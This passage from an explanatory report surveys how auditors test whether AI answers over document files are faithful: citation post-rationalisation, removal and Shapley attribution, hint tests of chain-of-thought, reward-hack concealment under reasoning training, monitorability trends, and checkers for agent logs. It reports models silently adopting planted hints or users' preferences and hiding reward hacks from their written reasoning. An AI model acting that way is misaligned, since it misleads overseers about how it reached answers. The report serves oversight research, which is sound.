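Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes on AI-Q. One replaced the research notes with snippets from the cited pages, and the other instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each change raised recall from about 64.5% to 70%, but each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain could be partly chance. Using snippets also raised precision from 87.6% to 94.1%.

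### Citing after the fact

A model can write an answer from memory and then attach a passage that agrees with it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a retrieved passage containing this fact without having used it. The citation is correct, and it looks the same as a citation to a passage the model did use. Under the paper's definition, a citation is faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and influenced it.

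Citations can score well without recording how a model reached its answer. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers with citations. The researchers then removed the citations and had a much smaller model add new ones. The new citations scored 59.8 on F1, which combines recall and precision, and the originals scored 59.7. The smaller model had no part in writing the answers, so its citations can't have recorded how Llama reached them.

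Wallat and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text could attract a citation. They had Cohere's Command R+ model answer questions from five passages. They then copied a few words, such as "Emperor penguin", from a cited statement into a different passage and ran the model again. It cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was random, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

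Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control that the original lacked. They measured how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words, and subtracted that rate:

Effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

If the model had already cited the passage for another sentence, the control rate was 100%. We therefore can't learn anything about the planted words by counting citations to such a passage, which casts doubt on the original 55%. For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the control rate was zero, so that part of the original method remains valid.

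On these uncited passages, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed the planted words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on web pages. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead, even though the article on Ledger was still there.

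The result shows that a few matching words can determine which passage a model cites. The test can't show that the model answered from memory. A passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" hints at the answer, so there is some reason to cite it. The new rates also don't show that models have improved since 2024, because the two studies used different models, planted different words and counted differently.

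Training a model to find right answers did not fix its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three existing search agents, all trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. Their rates on the Wikipedia questions ranged from 7.5% to 18.6%. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it rules out a big improvement but not a small one. In June 2026, *How Do LLMs Cite?* still called the faithfulness of citations an unverified assumption.

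### Removing a document

A more direct way to find what an answer depends on is a leave-one-out test like those in WILDTRACE, but run on the model's own answer. In the form that *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives, the score of document i is

score(i) = log P(answer | all documents) − log P(answer | all documents except i)

where P is the probability that the model writes the same answer. A high score means that the answer becomes much less likely without the document. For a file of 20 documents, this takes 21 runs, one with the full file and one without each document. Doing the same for every sentence of a long file would take thousands.

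ContextCite needs fewer runs. It removes about half of the sentences at random, records the probability of the original answer, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight and predicts the answer's probability from the weights of the sentences present. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough to identify the two mainly responsible for an answer about Antarctica.

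Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models from 2024, using news articles and Wikipedia pages. Removing the sentences ContextCite ranked highest lowered the answer's probability more than removing those picked by other methods. Ranking sentences by the model's attention weights worked almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so attention weights aren't a reliable shortcut.

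The results can also help find wrong answers. The researchers gave Llama only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. Llama distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better this way than when it checked them against the whole text. An auditor can likewise read the most influential passages and ask whether they support the conclusion.

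Removing text also shortens the input and moves whatever comes after, and either change can affect the answer on its own. Replacing the document with neutral text of the same length avoids this, as Liu and Liu did with the risk paragraphs. If the provider doesn't reveal the probabilities of the model's answers, the auditor has to estimate them by running each version of the file several times and counting the answers. With 25 runs, that estimate has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points.

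### Two documents, two cases

Leave-one-out scores are misleading when documents repeat or complete each other. Suppose a file has two documents, A and B, and v is the probability that the model gives a certain answer. With neither document, v is 0.1. If the documents repeat each other, either one is enough to raise v to 0.9. If they complete each other, v stays at 0.1 unless both are present.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
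|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| v(A) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| v(B) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| v(AB) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Interaction | −0.8 | +0.8 |

In the table, the leave-one-out score is a plain difference in probability, v(AB) − v(B) for document A. When either document alone is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both score 0. An auditor might conclude that the answer rests on neither and came from the model's memory. When both are needed, each scores 0.8, and the scores add up to 1.6, twice the total change.

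Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the change fairly. The method adds the documents one at a time in every possible order, records how much each raises the probability, and takes the average. For document A, this is

½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(AB) − v(B)]

When either document is enough, A adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. When both are needed, A adds nothing if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second. The average is 0.4 in both cases. The two documents' values now add up to the total change of 0.8, but they no longer show whether the answer needs both documents. A linear model fitted to all four combinations has the same weakness, because it also gives each document 0.4 in both cases.

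The interaction term separates the cases:

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

The interaction between documents is negative when they overlap and positive when they have more effect together than separately. In the pumping-station file, the log of 2 March and the roster should have a positive interaction, because a model can name Okafor only by using both. If the file contained a second copy of the roster, the interaction between the two copies should be negative. Leave-one-out would then give the roster a score of zero, although no other document lists who was on duty.

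Copies also dilute Shapley values. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) presents this as an advantage because it rewards publishers for unique content, but it is a drawback for an auditor. If 20 documents state the same decisive fact and any one of them is enough to produce the answer, each gets a value of only 0.04.

### Cutting the cost

An exact Shapley value requires the probability for every subset of the documents. Two documents have four subsets, but 20 have 1,048,576. At one second per run, testing them all would take 12 days.

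*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids these runs by having a language model split the answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point. The method takes the best source for each point, which makes exact Shapley values easy to calculate. But the scores measure support, not influence on the answer. Taking the best source also ignores joint support, so the log and the roster together would score no higher than the better of the two.

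*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the compute needed for leave-one-out by running the removals on a smaller model than the one that wrote the answer, or by narrowing the search from large blocks of text to smaller ones. The smaller the substitute model, the less closely its scores match the original's.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) searches for interactions, meaning pieces of text that matter in combination. An earlier method, *SPEX* (2025), could handle more than 1,000 pieces but needed about 20,000 runs for 100 pieces. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. In two tasks, the researchers found that when three pieces matter in combination, pairs of them usually matter too, and ProxySPEX relies on this pattern. It removes random selections of text, trains a set of decision trees to predict the effect, and uses the trees to identify the important combinations.

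On average, ProxySPEX predicted the effects of new removals about 15–25% better than a linear model. For n pieces of text, the researchers used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs. That is roughly 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 sentences, or 170 to 690 for 20 whole documents. The largest texts in these tests had 128 sentences or 512 words, so the results provide little evidence about accuracy on a file of hundreds of pages.

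*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the leave-one-out score of every token with a number of runs that does not grow with the input. The method gradually reduces the model's attention to tokens instead of deleting them. One backward pass through the model then gives an initial linear estimate of every token's effect. The method uses random combinations of tokens to correct for nonlinear effects, and tests the few most uncertain tokens individually.

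The number of runs needed for an error of about ε grows as √(log(1/ε))/ε, regardless of the file's length. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore takes about 12 times as many runs. The proof assumes that the more complicated combined effects shrink quickly enough, an assumption called stability. Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B fit this assumption, but that is a very small model tested on a small retrieval task. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have. It only speeds up the estimation of leave-one-out scores, so it would still give two copies of the roster zero each.

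An auditor who already suspects that two documents matter together can skip these methods and test the model on four versions of the file: with both documents, without the first, without the second, and without either. The rest of the file stays in every version, and the interaction term applies as before.

### Identity, order and cause

A citation check can confirm a person's identity only if the claim names the person and the source links that name to the title on the right date. A removal test can reveal a problem even when the summary says only "the duty engineer". If removing the roster leaves the false summary just as likely, the model probably wrote it without checking who was on duty, unless another document gives the same information. If removing the roster does change that likelihood, this is weaker evidence that the model checked, because a model that always picks the first name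 on the roster also depends on it without using the dates.

Removal tests can't show whether a model got the order right. A model that wrongly places the postponement after the handover depends on the log and the roster just as much as one that places it before. A strong positive interaction between the two documents shows that the model combined them, but not how. Changing a date is a better test. If the auditor moves the log entry from 2 to 6 March, the answer should change from Okafor to Lindt. Wallat and colleagues similarly propose that, if a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the source should change the answer or the evidence the model uses for it.

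Auditors can easily confuse what influenced the answer with what influenced the event. The alarm log may strongly affect what a model writes about the valve, even though the alarm did nothing to the valve. Only the content of the documents can support a causal claim, so the auditor has to rely on a strict citation check for such claims. A good checker should reject "The postponement caused the failure", whatever documents it cites, because the file doesn't show that anyone would have acted on the inspection in time. An auditor can test a checker on a few such sentences before trusting its scores.

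## Does the model's written reasoning show how it reached its conclusion?

Removing a document can show that an answer depends on it, but not how the model used it. The chain of thought appears to show this, but the model may have reached its answer another way and then written steps that fit. For example, if asked who postponed the inspection, a model may write that the log gives only a title, that the roster lists Okafor in that post until 4 March, and that Okafor therefore made the decision. An auditor can check each step against the file, but that doesn't establish that the model used those steps to reach the name. Researchers test whether it did by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, or by damaging the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

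### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. They added hints that should not affect the answer to a question, such as a remark that an expert favoured one of the options. The hints influenced the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their explanations. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length does not show that the reasoning is complete.

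Young then tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the hint 53.9% of the time when it was the user's opinion, but only 35.5% of the time when it was an answer presented as their own earlier one. An agent that works from its own notes may therefore stick to an early conclusion without recording that as its reason.

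The rates also depend on how researchers classify the reasoning. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models' rates mean little.

### Hints inside retrieved material

A hint in a quiz question is very different from an influence buried in a file. Suppose an agent investigating the valve failure opens the manager's emails, which make it obvious that the manager blames Lindt. The agent may lean towards that view without saying so in its written reasoning.

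In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In each task, the model had to respond to a contested matter, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. A cue revealed which side the user preferred. The cue was either a short summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, which is how agents receive retrieved documents.

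One language model judged whether the answer followed the preference and, separately, whether the reasoning recorded a decision to follow it. The researchers combined the two into a rate of silent adoption:

Silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records that decision in 40% of those, the rate of silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers.

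All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, with drops of 8 to 77 points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 points higher for cues from tools. The manager's emails would combine both conditions, since the agent would retrieve them and have to infer what the manager wanted.

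Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between cues from tools and cues from users for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often adopted the user's cues without saying so.

Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Luna look for answers tailored to a preference. When it saw both the answer and the reasoning, it ranked a tailored answer as more likely to be tailored than an untailored one 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer raised this rate by one or two percentage points for cues from the user and made no detectable difference for cues from tools. GPT-4o mini, a weaker monitor, improved slightly with the reasoning for both kinds of cue.

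The test is strict, because a model that mentions an email in its reasoning but not its decision to follow it is counted as not disclosing the email's influence. The test also concerns preferences, and a model may report more fully the facts it takes from a roster. The risk for an auditor is greatest when a file contains opinions about who was at fault.

### Damaged reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then let the model answer. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, it didn't need that half. According to Young, the effect of these changes varied substantially from task to task, so the same model may depend on its written steps for one question and hardly use them for another. The researchers used paraphrasing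 to test whether the exact wording carried a hidden message, and found no sign that this contributed much to accuracy.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, damaged the reasoning of 13 models on mathematics problems. Inserted arithmetic errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60%, but affected larger models much less. Skipped steps reduced small models' accuracy by about 10%, and superfluous steps reduced it by at most 6%. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning models mostly recover from such damage, though doing so makes them considerably less efficient.

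A model that reaches the right answer despite a mistake in its written reasoning may have read that reasoning closely enough to detect the mistake, or it may never have relied on that step. The answer alone doesn't distinguish the two, but a correction later in the text would suggest that the model detected the mistake.

This ambiguity is worse with documents because the model can still read the source. If an auditor changes "Okafor" to "Lindt" in the reasoning and the model still answers "Okafor", it may have reread the roster. Removing the roster would show whether the model can use the reasoning, but not whether it did so the first time.

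*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step of the model's reasoning, deletes everything after it and has the model answer from what remains, so the model can't correct the error in writing. Repeating this at different positions shows where a corrupted step affects the answer most.

Splitting a question into smaller ones can make a model's answer depend more on its written steps. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of corrupting the written reasoning. Models changed their final answer much more often when the reasoning was made up of subquestions and their answers than when it was ordinary reasoning. An auditor could ask in separate sessions who was on duty on 2, 6 and 12 March, then give the model only those answers and ask about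 the engineers' roles. The final answer would then have to come from steps the auditor can see.

### Training models to restate their evidence

Reasoning is easier to check if it quotes the facts it uses. Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *REFACT*, describe a way to train models to do this:

1. The researchers take questions from two existing collections in which annotators have marked the facts needed for each answer.
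2. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1, receives the question, the relevant passages and the marked facts. It writes reasoning that quotes a fact in numbered tags just before the inference that needs it. A quotation can be anything from a name to part of a paragraph.
3. A filter keeps the reasoning only if the tags are well formed, the answer is right, every quotation comes from the marked facts, and GPT-4o can work out the answer from the quotations alone.
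4. The researchers bury the passages in unrelated novels and journal articles, which brings the input to 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens.
5. Two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learn to imitate the reasoning.
6. Each model then writes four responses to every question, and reinforcement learning favours those with the higher reward:

Reward = 0.1 × format + 0.5 × right answer + 0.1 × genuine quotations + 0.3 × sufficient quotations

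The table compares the trained models with the originals on two sets of questions about long texts, LongBench v1 (scored by F1) and LongBench v2 (scored by accuracy).

| Test | Model | Score before | Score after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v1 | 4 billion | 53.0 | 55.3 | 969 | 401 |
| LongBench v1 | 8 billion | 56.0 | 58.4 | 1,177 | 677 |
| LongBench v2 | 4 billion | 27.7 | 27.6 | 3,045 | 944 |
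| LongBench v2 | 8 billion | 35.9 | 35.4 | 3,135 | 1,796 |

The clearest benefit is that the models wrote much less without becoming less accurate. Scores rose by 4 to 5 points on a third test, LV-Eval, which has inputs of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. The rewards for quotations contributed little to this accuracy. On LongBench v1, models that went through the same imitation stage but were rewarded only for format and correct answers scored within a point of models trained with the full method.

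The quotations improved more. The larger model restated an average of 7 facts per question instead of 22, and those facts matched the marked ones better (F1 rose from 41.2 to 51.0). An auditor would have fewer passages to check, and a larger share of them would be relevant.

REFACT tests whether the quotations are genuine and sufficient for the answer, but not whether the model used them to reach it. A model that just picked the first name on the roster could still quote the log and the roster and earn the full reward. To detect this, the researchers would have to alter a quoted fact and see whether the answer changed to match.

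Their closest test uses documents that contradict what the models learned in training. On single-step questions, the larger model gave the memorised answer 13.1% of the time, down from 20.8%. This is good evidence that it relied more on the document, but not that it relied on the sentence it quoted.

Rewarding the text of the reasoning can also backfire. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run that trained on the chain of thought. In that run, the share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. REFACT doesn't reward concealment, so it may not have this effect, but it gives a model no reason to mention an influence outside the quoted passages.

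*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a different reward, for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, whether that output is right or wrong. If a model wrongly blames Lindt, a reader should be able to predict that mistake from its reasoning. Training with this reward made reasoning more useful to monitors in three models whose reasoning had deteriorated, and more relevant to the answer in models without that problem. The reward doesn't guarantee a full explanation, since reasoning that only states the answer also predicts it well.

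### Right answers with incomplete trails

Models that haven't had such training often give a right answer with an incomplete evidence trail. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1,124 questions about 273 PDF documents, which averaged 51 pages and included tables and charts. A model had to name the relevant pages, mark the regions on them, state the facts it found there and then answer. Thirteen annotators prepared the correct version of each part.

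Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the most questions correctly, at 78.9%. GPT-5.4 answered 62.7% correctly, but 29% of its correct answers had a complete trail, the highest share of any model tested. Another 52% had a partly reliable trail, and 19% had a completely unreliable one. Fewer than one in five of all GPT-5.4's answers were therefore correct and had a complete trail.

Most models were weakest at marking the region, so a trail may fail because the model drew a box badly around a table it had read correctly. But models often got the facts wrong too. Only 59% of the facts that GPT-5.4 extracted from the right pages agreed with the evidence, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best model on this measure. Giving models the correct facts raised their accuracy more than giving them the correct pages or regions. An auditor should therefore compare each stated fact with the page, even when the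 page reference is right.

A complete trail would not prove faithfulness either, since a model could produce one after choosing its answer in another way.

### Summaries and compressed notes

Auditors can't read the full reasoning in many commercial products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show users of their recent models a summary instead. This is why most of the hint tests above use open models, so their rates may not apply to the strongest commercial ones.

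*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) indicates how much a shorter account can omit. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an open model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did, so someone who read only the answer would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. A summary of the reasoning may keep more than the answer does, but the reader can't tell what it left out.

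Agents add a further loss when they compress their notes. The table shows how three reasonable-looking rewrites could distort the pumping-station file.

| Version | Text | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| First note | On 2 March Okafor, duty engineer to 4 March, postponed the inspection. The valve failed on 8 March. The inspection would have shown corrosion. | |
| First rewrite | In early March the duty engineer postponed an inspection that would have shown corrosion. The valve failed on 8 March. | The name and the exact date are gone, and "early March" covers both engineers. |
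| Second rewrite | The valve failed after the duty engineer postponed an inspection. | The corrosion, which connected the two events, is gone. |
| Third rewrite | The duty engineer's postponement caused the valve failure. | An order of events has become a cause. |

An agent that reasons correctly from the last rewrite will still reach an unsupported conclusion, and its chain of thought will look sound. Small losses also add up. If each rewrite kept 90% of the remaining dates, about 59% would be left after five rewrites.

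Liu and Liu found large losses of this kind in notes that left out the key risk, and Hirsch and colleagues found them in AI-Q's summaries of several pages. Neither study counts lost dates, roles and causal links separately. An auditor can count each kind by listing 20 such details from a test file and checking how many remain after each rewrite.

Some systems record where in the source their notes come from. In *DocAtlas* (2026), an agent searches a document, reads selected pages and writes notes linked to those pages. It can review the notes before giving an answer with page references. The notes can still be wrong, but an auditor can compare them with the pages.

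### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Hint tests may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing out any steps, so its written reasoning may not mention the hint. But to follow a long series of roster swaps, the model may have to write down the intermediate rosters. If it does, an error in one of them is likely to be visible before it affects the answer.

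*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour better than those that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more informative. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls monitoring a model's reasoning promising but possibly fragile, and recommends using it alongside other safety methods.

However, models can make many errors with documents without writing down the mistaken step. For example, a model may assume as it reads that "duty engineer" means one person throughout. It could then accurately list the postponement, the alarm and the denial in its reasoning without saying whether the same person was on duty each time. An auditor therefore has to look for missing steps as well as check the written ones, especially with long files, where models tend to reason more briefly.

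Models are also getting better at working without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models do more unwritten reasoning when their base model predicts text better, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call these imperfect indicators, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence linking better text prediction to more unwritten reasoning.

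Britain's AI Security Institute has seen a similar trend while testing frontier models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

If the system allows it, an auditor can turn off the written reasoning and ask the same questions about several versions of the roster. If the model still names the right engineers, it can do the task without writing out its reasoning, so that reasoning is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. If it succeeds only with the reasoning on, it probably relies on the written steps to some extent, and checking them one by one is more likely to reveal where a wrong answer came from.

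## Can a person or another model check the work?

An auditor who doesn't have time to read a long file could give it to a second model, along with the first model's conclusion. But the second model may have the same weaknesses. Like the first, it may take "duty engineer" to mean one person throughout and approve the false summary.

How much the check helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes:

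P(an error survives) = P(the writer makes it) × P(the checker misses it, given that the writer made it)

Suppose a model confuses two people for one in 10% of its summaries. If a checker misses a fifth of these errors, 2% of the summaries still contain one after the check. If the checker misreads exactly the same files as the model, all 10% do, and its approval is no evidence that a summary is free of this error. An auditor can make such shared errors less likely by giving the checker different material or a different task, or by leaving part of the work to an ordinary program.

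### Letting a program check the sequence

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested whether models can judge if a sequence of events obeys a rule about the order of events. The sequences consisted of random observations, such as a red oval next to a deer, so a model couldn't guess what came next from general knowledge. A simple rule required one event to happen and a second to follow at any later point. A complex rule required at least one of 16 chains of events to occur in order. Half of the sequences obeyed the rule being tested, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

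The researchers made the task harder in three ways:

- **Gap:** They placed the two events between 1 and 1,000 steps apart. On the simple rule, smaller models began to slip at a gap of about 10 and ended up close to guessing, while the strongest models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the strongest models declined too.
- **Number of rules:** They asked about up to 20 rules at once. Accuracy fell as the number grew, again for the strongest models only when the rules were complex.
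- **Facts per step:** They described several entities in each step, only some of which mattered to the rule. The results followed the same pattern.

The sequences grew longer as the gap widened, so the first test doesn't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of length. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably perform well for longer. Wording the rule more precisely did not reliably help.

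Alamdari and colleagues therefore split the work. A model only labels what happens at each step, and a program called a monitor checks the sequence of labels. The rules are written in linear temporal logic, a notation that engineers have long used to verify software and hardware. Suppose the pumping station has this rule: whenever someone postpones an inspection, the post of duty engineer must not change hands until someone has told the incoming engineer. In temporal logic, that is

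□(postponed → (¬handover U told))

Here □ means "always", → means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The monitor goes through the events in order and rewrites the rule after each one, keeping only what still has to happen. On 2 March the model labels the log entry "postponed", which adds the requirement "no handover until told". On 5 March the roster shows "handover", but "told" has not appeared. No later event can undo this, so the monitor reports a violation and lists the steps that led to it.

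If all the labels are right, a reported violation is certain. But the monitor treats an unrecorded event as one that didn't happen, so if Okafor had told Lindt by phone, it would still report a violation. In this file, the interview note makes such a call unlikely.

The researchers compared the monitor with models that judged whole logs themselves. The logs came from agents that delivered packages, cooked meals or ran science experiments in simulated worlds. The monitor did best, and even with a small model as its labeller, it matched or beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their results, which suggests that they had trouble following the sequence rather than recognising single events. The comparison somewhat favours the monitor, because the answer key came from the same monitor with perfect labels, so only labelling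 errors could lower its score. Models labelled 98–99% of the facts correctly in the science logs but only 77–79% in the delivery logs.

An agent's log already lists its actions in order, whereas a model reading a file of reports would first have to put the events in order. If it misplaces an event, the monitor will check a consistent but wrong timeline. The monitor also can't correct a label that attributes Lindt's action to Okafor. Someone has to write the rule in advance, so the method suits known obligations, such as notice periods and approvals, better than open questions about what went wrong.

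### Finding the faulty step

If an agent reached the conclusion after many searches and notes, an auditor may want to know where it first went wrong. In the pumping-station case, that might be the note in which the agent replaced "Okafor" with "the duty engineer". Several tests measure how well models find such steps in agents' records.

For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 841 errors in 148 records of web research and software repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, correctly identified both the location and type of error in only 11% of cases. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, which tests whether a method can find the agent and step that caused a team of agents to fail. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact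 step in only 14.2%.

Scores on both tests have since risen. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe Sauron, a checker that looks up small pieces of a record and compares each claim with its source before relying on it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 44% of the marked errors in TRAIL's web research records, compared with 22% when the same model read each record in one pass. Flagging wrong places as well does not lower these scores.

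Two tests use longer records. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces Traverse, and *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The table gives the best result on each test among the systems compared.

| Test | What the checker must name | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
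| TRAIL, web research | Place and kind of each error | Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% |
| TRAIL, software | Place and kind of each error | Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% |
| Who&When | Step that decided the failure | Best of five older methods, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.4% |
| Traverse, software | First mistake | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% |
| Traverse, computer use | First mistake | GPT-5.5 | 32.3% |
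| LongRCA, 200-run sample | Earliest decisive error that nobody repaired | Kimi K3 with the researchers' method | 31.5% |

In one LongRCA run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as the totals for two nights. A later check corrected the food budget but not the hotel total, so the error remained in the final plan. A checker that reads only the end of such a record sees a plan that appears to have been verified.

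Reading less at a time also helps a model find errors in a log. GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step in 17.0% of the sampled runs when it read the whole log, and in 30.0% with the researchers' method. The method summarises the log in segments, uses the summaries to pick suspicious steps, and then retrieves their original text. If the log contains the earlier instruction behind a step, the method retrieves that too, to check whether the error was already in the instruction.

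People also find it hard to identify the decisive step in a failed run. When two computer science students annotated the same run for LongRCA, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Experts later settled the disagreements. A score of 30% is therefore closer to human performance than it looks, and some failures may not have one decisive step.

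The scores for deciding whether a run failed at all make the task look easier than it is, because so many runs in the test failed. In Traverse, the best F1 was 69.9% for software and 88.2% for computer use, but a checker that called every run a failure would score about 68% and 86%. On software, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failed runs, while GPT-5.5 caught 82% of them, but about two in five of its alarms were false. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on the annotated runs and report that it located first mistakes better than the large models did.

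High scores for locating a step can also mean little. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time in the data they examined. Most of the agents had failed by giving up, and the label for such a failure is by convention the point where the agent gave up. By replaying runs, the researchers could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. An auditor choosing a checker should ask how much better it does than a rule such as always naming the last step, which doesn't involve reading the record.

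### How carefully people check

A person could catch what a model misses, but most people rarely open the sources. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They hardly ever followed the links inside Google's AI summaries. These were everyday searches, and a lawyer preparing a filing has more reason to check.

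Study participants check citations more often, though still not much. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people using ChatGPT hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates of any system tested. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. Those who checked more trusted the answers less, either because of what they found or because they were already suspicious.

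People who put in more effort may still miss a bad source. In a large experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants spent longer on the first answer when it came with references. But invalid references had no significant effect on their trust, so there was no sign that they had noticed them. They averaged a little under a minute per task, far too little time to compare several documents.

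People who don't know the subject are also easy to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments from November 2026 in which models were as persuasive when arguing for a falsehood as for the truth if the listener was unsure. Arguments for falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. A manager who hasn't read the file is more like the unsure listeners, so asking the model to defend its summary may only make an error more convincing.

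These studies don't measure how well reviewers catch errors that span documents. Such errors are probably harder to catch than a bad link, because the manager would have to open a roster that the summary never cites. On AA-LCR, people largely agreed with the right answers once they saw them, which is a little more encouraging. Showing a reviewer two rival conclusions might therefore work better than showing one.

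### Debate over a text the judge can't read

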